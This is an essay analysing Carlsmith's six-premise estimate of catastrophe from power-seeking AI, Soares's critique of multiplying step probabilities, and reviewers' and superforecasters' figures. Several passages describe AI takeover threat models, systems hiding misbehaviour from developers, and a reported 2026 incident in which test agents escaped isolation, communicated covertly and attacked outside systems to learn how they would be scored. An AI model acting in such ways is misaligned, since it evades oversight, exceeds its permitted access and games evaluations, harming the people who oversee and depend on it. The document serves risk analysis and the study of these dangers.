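Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that APS systems will not become feasible by 2070. The requirements are irrelevant in those futures, because humanity avoids his catastrophe whether or not alignment would have been easy and researchers competent. If APS systems do become feasible, his probabilities for the other five premises multiply to about 7.9%. He says his numbers would go up for later dates, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems arrive.

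Soares worded his example as a list of what humanity needs to "make it to 2070 alive", which also covers futures without advanced AI. But anyone judging the chance that alignment is easy, or that the research culture is competent, is probably picturing a world in which dangerous AI is on its way. If so, the 22.5% applies only to futures in which APS systems arrive, and the fair comparison is between a 77.5% risk and the 7.9% that Carlsmith's numbers give for those same futures. The ratio between the two risks then falls from fifteen to about ten.

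The correction can also go the other way. Adding Carlsmith's 35% of futures without APS systems to Soares's example raises the chance of survival from 22.5% to 35% + 65% × 22.5%, or about 50%. The remaining risk of about 50% is still far above Carlsmith's 5%, but about a third of the original 77.5% came from applying the requirements to futures that may not need them. Restricting the list to futures with APS systems also affects r. Carlsmith's estimates imply a survival chance of about 92% in those futures, so someone who accepts the 22.5% would need an r of about 90% to agree with him.

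The scope explains less of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, who both answered the three-premise version. Removing that version's timelines premise raises Carlsmith's risk estimate from 4.55% to 7% and Soares's from 77% to about 90%. The gap grows from 72 to 83 percentage points because they disagree most about what happens after the systems arrive.

Even these answers do not describe exactly the same systems. Soares said he was substituting his own category of worrying AI, defined by the ability to reason long and deeply enough to reach technologies such as nanomachines. He thought strategic awareness mattered less, and he used a weaker notion of planning than Carlsmith's. He suspected that this had affected his answer about whether misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe. Someone who imagines more dangerous systems will naturally think disaster more likely, even if they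 agree with Carlsmith about everything else.

Soares's and Carlsmith's tests also cover different outcomes. Permanent AI control over people who are still alive would pass Soares's test but not Carlsmith's. If everyone died because someone misused an aligned system, that would fail Soares's test without adding to Carlsmith's 5%.

Wei Dai, another commenter on Carlsmith's draft, warned that such boundaries can mislead readers. An estimator can lower the estimated risk from misaligned AI by defining it narrowly, which moves some disasters into the broader category of AI-related risks. The narrower figure may be accurate, but a reader who takes it for the whole risk will feel too safe. Dai asked Carlsmith to also estimate the risk from AI of every kind and the existential risk from all sources. These estimates would also make his work easier to compare with a success list, since survival requires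 avoiding every kind of fatal disaster.

### Adding steps to either list

Anyone can make a product smaller by adding steps. Ten extra steps at 99% each multiply it by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so they cut it by roughly a tenth. The direction of the error depends on the list:

| | Carlsmith's six premises | Soares's three requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Original product | 5.1% chance of catastrophe | 22.5% chance of survival |
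| With ten more steps at 99% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| With ten more steps at 95% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| Effect on the estimated risk | Lowers it | Raises it |

Extra steps are easy to find. A catastrophe in 2070 requires that no asteroid has wiped out humanity first and that no nuclear war has permanently ended AI research. A good outcome requires that no plague has killed the leading alignment researchers. Some of these conditions deserve a probability much higher than 99%, and a step that is certain should get 100%, which has the same effect as leaving it out. When Soares answered Carlsmith's six premises, he gave 100% both to strong incentives and to the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

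In *Hero Licensing*, which Rob Bensinger quoted in the thread on Carlsmith's draft, Yudkowsky warns about the same problem in lists of successes. He describes people who estimate a project's chance of success by listing everything that might go wrong and multiplying the chances of avoiding each problem. He thought this would make most real projects look doomed by the fourth factor, including ones that succeed, such as his own popular Harry Potter fan fiction.

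That criticism applies at least as directly to a list like Soares's as to Carlsmith's, since both the project and humanity's survival are successes that supposedly require many things to go right. A low product from a success list is therefore no more trustworthy than one from a failure list. The criticism does not apply to Soares's proposal to use the list to check another estimate.

Adding an irrelevant premise makes a floor less informative, but it can make a ceiling false. If someone adds the premise that a fair coin lands heads to Carlsmith's list, the product falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. This is still a true floor on the probability of catastrophe, because the original premises are enough for catastrophe however the coin lands. If someone adds the coin to Soares's requirements, the product falls from 22.5% to 11.25%. This is not a true ceiling on the probability of survival, because humanity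 can survive when the coin lands tails.

The formula with r can correct the mistake. If 22.5% was the right chance of survival before the coin toss was added to the list, it still is, but half of it now comes from futures in which the coin lands tails. The chance of missing at least one item is now 88.75%, so r has to rise from zero to 12.7% to keep the total at 22.5%. Someone who leaves r at zero will wrongly conclude that the coin toss has halved humanity's chance of survival.

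Real additions to the list are harder to judge than a coin toss. Some of the sixteen items on Soares's 2022 list can substitute for others, and for each such item an estimator has to increase r to allow for futures in which humanity manages without it.

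## Causes that several steps share

The steps in an argument about AI may go well or badly together. Soares thought they would, because "some underlying force" probably connects them. That was one of his reasons for giving the later steps much higher probabilities once the first one or two have come true. For example, a government too slow to regulate AI research may also be too slow to stop a reckless deployment and to contain the damage. Someone who gives each of these failures a 40% chance and multiplies is treating them as independent, even though they share a cause.

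### Harsh and mild worlds

Suppose an argument has three steps, and the world is either harsh or mild. There is a 30% chance that it is harsh, in which case each step has a 90% chance of going badly. Otherwise it is mild, and each step has a 20% chance of going badly. Within either kind of world the steps are independent, so the kind of world is all that connects them. (The numbers are invented.)

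If there is a 30% chance that the world is harsh, with each step 90% likely to go badly, and a 70% chance that it is mild, with each step 20% likely to go badly, then each step has a 41% chance of going badly overall. Multiplying three of these overall figures gives 6.9%. But all three steps go badly 72.9% of the time in a harsh world and 0.8% of the time in a mild one, for a weighted average of 22.4%. Multiplying the overall figures therefore understates the risk by more than two-thirds.

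It goes wrong because each bad step is evidence that the world is harsh:

| Step | Chance that the world is harsh, if all earlier steps went badly | Chance that this step also goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% |

Multiplying the three figures in the last column gives the correct 22.4%. The method therefore works if the estimator is willing to write 83% for a step that seemed 41% likely at first.

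Good results cluster in the same way. Each step has a 59% chance of going well. If the steps were independent, all three would go well 20.5% of the time, but because they are linked, the true chance is 35.9%. Treating them as independent therefore understates the chance that all three go well and the chance that all three go badly. It also overstates the chance of a mixed outcome, giving 72.6% instead of 41.7%.

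Allowing for the link between steps raises the risk from 6.9% to 22.4% for someone who thinks a catastrophe takes three failures, but lowers it from 79.5% to 64.1% for someone who thinks survival takes three successes. Soares's point about an underlying force is a reason to think Carlsmith's product is too low. As Soares later conceded, it is equally a reason to distrust a very low chance of survival that comes from multiplying a list of requirements.

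Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional, but he may not have raised the later ones enough. If he had given step 4 (a trillion dollars of damage) 80% rather than 65%, and step 5 (permanent disempowerment) 60% rather than 40%, his total would have been 9.5%. That is nearly double his 5.1%, but still far from Soares's estimate.

How much the probability of a later step should rise also depends on how strongly the earlier step's outcome indicates which world the estimator is in. In the example, a step is four and a half times as likely to go badly in a harsh world as in a mild one. If the first step had a 90% chance of going badly in both worlds, seeing it go badly would give her no evidence about which world she was in, and her probabilities for the later steps would not change.

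### Making the cause a premise

Carlsmith agreed with Soares that a shared cause could make later steps much more likely. He proposed making that cause a separate premise in the argument. For example, if Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was, and also allow for the possibility that he could win without being one.

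To see how a shared cause changes Nate Silver's forecast, suppose there was a 15% chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner. If he was, he had an 85% chance of passing each of the six stages, and if he wasn't, he had a 40% chance. (These numbers are invented too.) His average chance per stage is about 47%, close to Silver's 50%, and multiplying that average across six stages gives 1%. Calculating the two cases separately and weighting them by their probabilities gives 6%. The difference grows as he passes more stages. After four, he is probably an effective campaigner, and his chance of passing the last two is 60%. Silver's figures implied 25%, and the prediction markets cited in *Multiple stage fallacy* gave 75%.

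Who makes a prediction can also affect how likely its steps are to occur together. Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive who announces a detailed plan for her company. The parts of the plan are more likely to all happen than if a stranger had announced it, because she has the power to carry it out and may have foreseen what would work.

He named three causes that might connect the steps of the AI argument:

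- fast or concentrated take-off
- general civilisational incompetence
- Eliezer Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general"

Take-off is the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes several ideas that people often confuse. A *fast* take-off happens quickly. A *discontinuous* one happens much faster than past trends would have predicted. A *concentrated* one leaves a single company, government or AI system far ahead of everyone else. Any of these could link steps 4 and 5, since people who had little time to learn from small failures would also have little time to recover from large ones. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise without any of them, so a list that made fast take-off a required premise would again leave out some catastrophes.

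Soares put less weight on speed. In a reply that Rob Bensinger summarised, he said that AI's help in building better AI might determine whether the final period lasts three months or three years, but that this mattered much less for survival than how well prepared people were when it began. The shared cause he had in mind is closer to incompetence, which could make researchers slow to solve alignment, developers careless about what they deploy, and governments unable to fix the resulting problems.

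However, Carlsmith doubted that one cause could account for everything. The difficulty of alignment seemed to him to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well societies respond. If building a safe system takes a certain insight, a foolish government does not make that insight harder to reach. He therefore thought these steps were most plausibly linked through our knowledge of them. For instance, if Yudkowsky were right about one step, that would be a reason to trust him about the others, even if the facts had no common cause.

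The doubt is sound for what Carlsmith called the "absolute" ease of alignment, but his third premise concerns whether safe systems will be much harder to build than tempting, dangerous ones at the time people are building them. If AI arrives in 2035, researchers will have had thirty years less to work on the problem than if it arrives in 2065. Timing and this practical difficulty are therefore connected, although one doesn't determine the other.

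Some steps may even be negatively correlated. Carlsmith observes that if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect trouble making the robots profitable, and we shouldn't expect large numbers of them to kill people's cats. Obvious alignment problems might keep dangerous systems off the market, so a bad result at step 3 could make step 4 less likely. The worrying case is systems that look useful and well behaved until after people have come to depend on them.

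Adding the cause as a premise makes the reasoning clearer, but the result then depends heavily on the probability assigned to that cause. In the example with two worlds, 21.9 of the 22.4 percentage points come from the harsh one. If the harsh world's probability were 10% instead of 30%, the chance of three failures would be 8%, and if it were 50%, the chance would be 37%. There is no established figure for how incompetent civilisation is. Carlsmith hoped to try versions of the argument based on timelines, competence and take-off, each of which would leave a substantial risk even if that factor turned out well.

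### Whether people would heed a warning

Soares and Carlsmith discussed one link in detail, between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to cause that much damage without also being able to end human control. He compared a million hours of work by six-year-olds, which might be useless for some task, with a million hours by fourteen-year-olds, which might be useful. If researchers spent years raising a system from the level of a rat to that of a monkey, he wrote, they "might blow straight past the relevant threshold in a weekend". He admitted that the analogy was poor. He was also happy to discuss $10 trillion of damage instead, because one trillion no longer seemed like much to him.

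Carlsmith was not convinced that a technology's effects arrive so suddenly. He pointed out that although flying differs sharply from not flying, the first powered aeroplanes of 1903 travelled only hundreds of feet, and planes took years to be able to cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded when Soares compared trained software engineers with six-year-olds. He found it plausible that a model ten times larger than the last could think so much better that its abilities leapt ahead, and he had been considering a higher probability for step 5 for this reason.

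If Soares is right that the range between a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment is narrow, steps 4 and 5 are more closely linked, but this doesn't show that catastrophe is more likely. Carlsmith's figures imply that, if the first three premises hold, misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to disempower humanity in 26% of futures. In another 39%, they do the damage and people recover. A narrow range means that most of that 39% must be reassigned. Some of those futures may end in disempowerment, but in others the systems may never do a trillion dollars of damage. Reassigning all of them to disempowerment raises Carlsmith's total to 12.8%, while reassigning half raises it to 9%. If they all became futures without major damage, step 4 would fall to 26%, step 5 would rise to 100%, and the total would still be 5.1%.

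Second, Soares argued that people would waste a warning, as he thought they were wasting Covid-19, a "10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics". He bet that the pandemic would not even lead governments to build and maintain the means of producing vaccines quickly. He expected that after an AI disaster, researchers and companies would say the system had made its mistake only because it was too stupid, and would carry on.

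He defended this view again in October 2022 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a LessWrong post under his username, So8res (2022). In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Yudkowsky write that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might lead to a minimal or unserious response, or one that backfires disastrously. They again compare this with Covid-19, and note that laboratories had leaked dangerous pathogens fairly regularly before the pandemic despite the rules.

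Societies do sometimes give up a technology that seemed to have strong incentives behind it. Carlsmith answered with the example of nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were much smaller than Covid-19, but they helped cause large cuts in nuclear energy use in countries such as the United States, and he thinks these cuts may have done more harm than good. He adds in the report that someone in 1950 would probably have expected many more nuclear weapons by 2021 than there were, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

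Carlsmith then imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before an extreme effort, such as turning off the whole internet and destroying many computers, brings it under control. He could easily picture bans on research after this, and countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the system would have to be able to kill 50 million people but not everyone else.

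So they disagreed less about that disaster than about how often similar ones would occur and how people would respond to milder ones. Their historical examples can't settle either point. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, so it is an ambiguous warning about laboratories. A country that closed its nuclear plants could burn coal or gas, but one that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute and might fear that its rivals would continue. That difference favours Soares. But Carlsmith's examples show that the accident doesn't have to be enormous. He puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $770 billion, close to his trillion-dollar mark, but Three Mile Island was far smaller and still did lasting damage to the nuclear industry.

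Carlsmith did not think warnings alone would be enough. People may recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and developers may correct a system's behaviour without correcting its goals. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so visible failures may become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause. People could then mistake a few years of better concealment for progress.

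### What the events of 2026 suggest

Five years after the exchange, there is some evidence on several of the steps, including forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that bear on the first. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its July 2026 list of AGI questions, gives August 2028 as the date for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

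All of these dates fall before 2070, which supports Carlsmith's 65% for step 1 and perhaps a figure closer to Soares's 85%. But the institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much broader range of work than Carlsmith requires of an APS system.

If steps 1 and 2 are certain, Carlsmith's other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%. But keeping those four fixed assumes that the arrival of APS systems, and strong incentives to build them, are not evidence about the remaining steps.

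Suppose instead that a reader starts with an 80% chance that Carlsmith's six probabilities are about right and a 20% chance that Soares's are. Her estimate of the overall risk is then about 18%. Carlsmith gave a 52% chance that the first two steps both occur, and Soares gave 85%. If both occur, she should raise the chance that Soares is right from 20% to 29%, and her estimate of the overall risk rises to 31%. About half of this increase comes from no longer doubting the first two steps, and the rest comes from trusting Soares more. Step 3 would better distinguish the two views, because Soares gave it 90% and Carlsmith 40%. If it occurred as well, her confidence in Soares would reach 48%.

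In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined in. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test would score them.

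This incident resembles what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment", in which a system gains influence outside its test environment before anyone has decided to release it. The agents gained access their developers had not intended, and they did so because it was useful for something else. The worry about power-seeking is based on this pattern. But the agents were trying to understand a test, and METR's finding doesn't show that they wanted lasting power over people. The incident therefore falls far short of fulfilling step 4, though it makes that step easier to imagine.

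It also counts a little against the idea that the first serious failure would be the last. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warning before a catastrophe, and suggests that this assumption looks weaker now that AI's abilities have proved uneven and take-off may be slow. Soares could reply that he never denied there would be small failures, because his claim was about systems able to do trillions of dollars of damage. Nobody has yet seen how such systems behave.

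The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it paused training again after further incidents, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

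Soares had predicted that a warning probably wouldn't "even make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research. Pausing training and withholding a finished model did make a dent, at some loss to the company, so events fit Carlsmith's expectation better on this point. The company needed a second pause within weeks, which fits Carlsmith's warning that people may recognise a problem before they can solve it. The second pause could also fit Soares's picture of developers who retrain a system until its bad behaviour is no longer visible, but the public record doesn't show whether this happened.

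The political response was weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Carlsmith had suggested that serious failures might lead to new laws, product recalls and international agreements. An accord that companies may ignore is closer to the minimal response Soares expected, although governments had had less than three months to react to the July attack.

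None of this is a strong test of step 5, because the incidents did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. A company can easily pause for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, but that doesn't tell us whether it would give up its main product after a disaster, or whether a government would force it to while a rival country pressed ahead. People who respond mildly to a minor incident might also respond much more strongly to 50 million deaths. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning works best if it is early enough to act on, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and surprises people. The July attack was early and sudden, but it harmed computer systems that most people never see, and it would have been less surprising to anyone already worried about AI agents.

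A strong response would have been more informative than a weak one. Some countries turned away from nuclear power after accidents that killed few people or none. If governments had similarly passed binding limits on AI after an incident this small, Soares would have had to explain why they would do less after a larger one. They did not, so Carlsmith can still say that the incident was too minor to prompt a strong response.

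## The step probabilities the reviewers gave

Carlsmith's twelve public reviewers answered nearly the same questions, so their numbers are a partial test of the complaint that using six premises makes an estimate too low. Their risk estimates run from 0.00002% to over 77%. Eight of the twelve fall between 0.1% and 40%, the range Carlsmith got from his own low and high guesses.

Besides Soares, Lifland, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Thorstad, the reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*. Anonymous 1 was a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 was an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith published a summary of their probabilities beside his own. The table lists them in order of stated total, along with the product of each person's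 step probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
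| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | at most 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
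| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.0005% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Soares's stated total comes from the three-premise version, while his six probabilities are his quick answers to the six-premise version. Wallace gave no figure for step 6, so that step counts as certain in his product. Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to interpret because Carlsmith could not tell whether the first meant "over 99%" or "over 0.99%", and he suspected that this reviewer had misunderstood step 6.

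The reviewers' stated totals don't all describe the same event. Lifland gave 30% for the six premises and a separate 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Carlsmith labelled the totals as overall estimates that reviewers had not necessarily calculated from their step probabilities.

The median stated total is a little under 3%, while the mean is about 17% because three large estimates pull it up. Neither average is very useful for a group of twelve reviewers whom Open Philanthropy chose partly for their differing views. The individual rows are more useful because they show what each reviewer had to believe to reach a high or low total.

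### When the total differs from the product

Most of the reviewers' stated totals match the product of their step probabilities, apart from rounding. We therefore can't infer from them what those reviewers would have said without seeing the six premises.

Kokotajlo's total is the clearest exception. His steps multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. In a comment under Carlsmith's post, he explained that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. To reach 65% from the six premises while keeping his 77% for timelines, he would have to average 97% on the other five steps instead of 89%. Those two averages are hard to tell apart by introspection, but over five steps the difference changes the total risk by 21 percentage points.

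Some of those 21 points could come from catastrophes that occur even though a premise is false, rather than from errors in his steps. If all of them did, the chance of catastrophe in futures where at least one premise fails would be about 38%, against the 1% or 2% that Carlsmith allowed. Kokotajlo also argued that even a little deference to pessimists should raise the estimate, which is a reason to adjust the total without changing any particular step. He thought much of the case for optimism depends on warning shots or is correlated with them, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. Without suitable warning shots, several steps would go badly together.

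Garfinkel's probabilities, at the low end of the range, multiply to 0.4%. This surprised him, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the large number of conditions had biased his estimate downward, even if the argument really does have that many. Carlsmith replied that he was also sympathetic to this idea and was thinking about how to address the problem.

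Raising the average step probability from about 40% to 52% is enough to multiply the risk by five, from 0.4% to 2%. The same fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's 5% to about 26%, while Kokotajlo's correction, a factor of 1.5, would raise it to 7.7%. Either change would matter, but Carlsmith's estimate would still be far from Soares's.

The direct guess isn't necessarily the better one, though. Garfinkel may have absorbed "a couple of percent" from people around him, and working through the steps may have corrected it. He also wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to assign any probability to the report's central claim because he didn't fully understand what it meant. He knew that killing or imprisoning everyone would count as permanent disempowerment, but he wasn't sure what else would.

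Garfinkel asked whether ordinary humans would count as disempowered in the world of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy run by emulated human minds. Carlsmith answered that it depended on whether the emulations were human and, if they weren't, on how far people had intended the change. He considered it an edge case if humans drifted into such a world through voluntary trades, though most would have rejected it on reflection. Garfinkel's 30% for step 5 therefore depends partly on which futures he counted as disempowerment, and someone with the same expectations could honestly have written 20% or 45%. Reviewers were asked only for "rough subjective probabilities", which Open Philanthropy described as giving a loose sense of where each reviewer stood.

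Soares is the only reviewer who answered both the short and the long version. He gave alignment difficulty 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The long version made that figure conditional on incentives as well, but he had given incentives 100%, so the extra condition should have made no difference. His single 95% for catastrophe also became two 95% figures, which multiply to about 90%. These two changes account for the gap between his totals and are a small example of the drift he warned about.

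Going from three steps to six multiplied Soares's total by 0.9 and Carlsmith's by 1.1. Both changes are small compared with the fifteenfold gap between their totals.

### The steps that separate high and low estimates

Dividing Soares's and Lifland's answers by Carlsmith's at each step shows how much that step contributes to the difference between their products and his. Multiplying the ratios in a column gives the ratio of that reviewer's product to Carlsmith's.

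| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith | Lifland | Lifland ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 65% | 1.0 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 75% | 1.9 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 95% | 1.0 |
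| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 | 30% | 5.8 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment contribute most in both cases. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for those two steps and kept his own for the other four, his total would be 27%. If Soares used Carlsmith's two figures, his total would fall to 13%.

The same two steps, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, account for most of the gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad. Carlsmith's product is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, with alignment difficulty accounting for a factor of 400 and disempowerment for another factor of 80. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that systems with many different goals would seek power, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

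Even someone who finds Thorstad's reasons persuasive should hesitate to accept his total of 0.00002%. If she gives a 99% chance that his six numbers are about right and a 1% chance that Carlsmith's are, her total is about 0.05%. That is more than 2,000 times Thorstad's, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance she gives Carlsmith's numbers.

Commenters on Carlsmith's post argued about such extreme answers. One laughed at Thorstad's total. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities must give most of them a very low probability, but also found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous. One suggestion was that people should be more hesitant about very low probabilities in a chain than about very high ones. A step at 100% leaves the product unchanged, while a step at 0.1% keeps it at or below 0.1% whatever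 the other steps are.

That suggestion matters to the dispute because Soares's complaint is about middling probabilities. Answering 50% at every step would give a total of 1.6%. Four of the twelve reviewers had lower totals, so they gave at least some steps low probabilities, and a reluctance to go above 50% can't fully explain their totals. They may still have failed to imagine the earlier premises coming true, which could make a later step seem less likely than it should.

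Reviewers can also give the same total while expecting different things from the technology. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both state 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems will probably not be feasible by 2070, but his other answers imply a risk of up to 17% if they are, about twice Carlsmith's 7.9% under the same condition. Anonymous 1 thinks APS systems are very likely to be feasible by then, but gives answers that imply a risk of only 2.5% if they are. News that such systems had become feasible would therefore raise Wallace's estimate sharply but barely change Anonymous 1's.

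### Who objected to the form

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all complained that the list of premises leads people to guess too low, and they have the three highest totals. Counting Soares's answers to the long version, 12 of their 18 answers were 90% or more, compared with 7 of 52 from the other nine reviewers.

A habit of avoiding high numbers would produce this pattern among the nine, but so would real doubt about the premises. The arithmetic also requires it, since the total from six steps can't be high unless several of the probabilities are high. People who already think the risk is high have a reason to look for flaws in a method that gives most other people a low answer. They may still be right, and Garfinkel, whose estimate was much lower, came to share part of their worry.

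Lifland accepted Carlsmith's figures for timelines and for catastrophe and disliked the way the list was framed, but he still got 30% from it, nearly six times Carlsmith's total. The list format therefore doesn't force a low answer on someone willing to assign probabilities of 75%, 80% and 90%, though it may influence whether other people are willing to assign them.

Reviewers had also read Carlsmith's own numbers. Aschenbrenner's answers to steps 2, 3 and 4 are 80%, 40% and 65%, the same as Carlsmith's, and Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace also gave 80% for incentives. Some matches are expected because people tend to choose round numbers, but three in a row suggests that Aschenbrenner started from the report's estimates and changed only the ones he had a view about. If so, the reviewers' answers are less independent than twelve separate rows make them look.

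To measure how the form of the list affects people's estimates, somebody would have to randomly assign similar people to a list of failures or a list of successes, or ask the same people to complete both under the same definitions. Open Philanthropy did neither. Lifland came closest to completing both. He gave 30% for Carlsmith's premises and, in a forum post from the same period, a 50% chance of success divided among three routes. But the post covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and had no 2070 deadline, so the higher risk could come from the wider question. Soares's three requirements don't provide this comparison either, because the probabilities he attached to them were not his own.

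Nanda thought it would be better to make warning shots a separate step, while Anonymous 1 asked for a simpler structure with less detail. The extra step would make Nanda's reasoning easier to follow, but by Soares's argument it would also give a cautious person another chance to lower the product.

### One failure or many

Aschenbrenner gave a probability of 20% for the disempowerment step. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he argued that society already restrains powerful agents whose aims conflict with most people's. His examples were China, which he called very misaligned and probably power-seeking, and Amazon. Rivals and institutions limit what each can do, and he expected them to limit misaligned AI too.

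He listed several ways of fighting back:

- Specialised AI systems could defend computer networks against hacking.
- People could order one AI system to counter another, such as a rival country's robot army.
- The US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips to a rogue system, and missiles could destroy its data centres.
- After a frightening but limited failure, governments could halt work on such systems while researchers used narrower AI to solve alignment.

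He made exceptions for a sudden leap by one system and for a long deception shared by many systems. But he found the deception implausible because it would have to include systems that opposing militaries built to fight each other, and any of them might fail early or expose the others.

Carlsmith answered that many competing systems could leave humans powerless without any single one taking over. Humans compete fiercely with one another, and chimpanzees still have no say in the result. He imagined powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check indefinitely while people lost the ability to compete with any of them.

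He also thought many systems could fail together for an obvious reason: nobody may have worked out how to align them. Suppose five militaries each deploy a system with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, all five are misaligned about 3% of the time. If they all depend on whether one alignment method works, all five are misaligned 50% of the time. Aschenbrenner pictured catastrophe as a long series of separate failures, while Carlsmith pictured one failure with many results, so their answers to step 5 would differ even if they agreed on each system's chance of being misaligned.

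The exchange also contains a possible case of the conditioning problem. Step 5 assumes step 3, that safe APS systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people still want to use. When Aschenbrenner proposed telling one system to fight another, Carlsmith pointed out that the system doing the fighting is, by hypothesis, also one that will seek power on some inputs. Winning the fight would also give people a reason to grant it more resources and autonomy. Aschenbrenner may have assumed more control over the systems than his earlier assumptions allowed.

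But those assumptions don't rule out everything on his list. Under step 3, safe systems are harder to build but still possible, and governments would still have weapons, narrower AI and physical control of many computers. Carlsmith regarded most of these as temporary fixes, because APS systems would keep improving. He added that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, so a misaligned one might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. Aschenbrenner said research on sudden take-off and on coordinated deception could substantially change his estimate.

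### The superforecasters

The Future Fund started the superforecaster project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment labelled ten of its 21 reviewers AI experts and the other eleven non-experts. The reviewers first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own estimates. Everyone could change their answers one last time in May 2023.

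| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the 21, working alone | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
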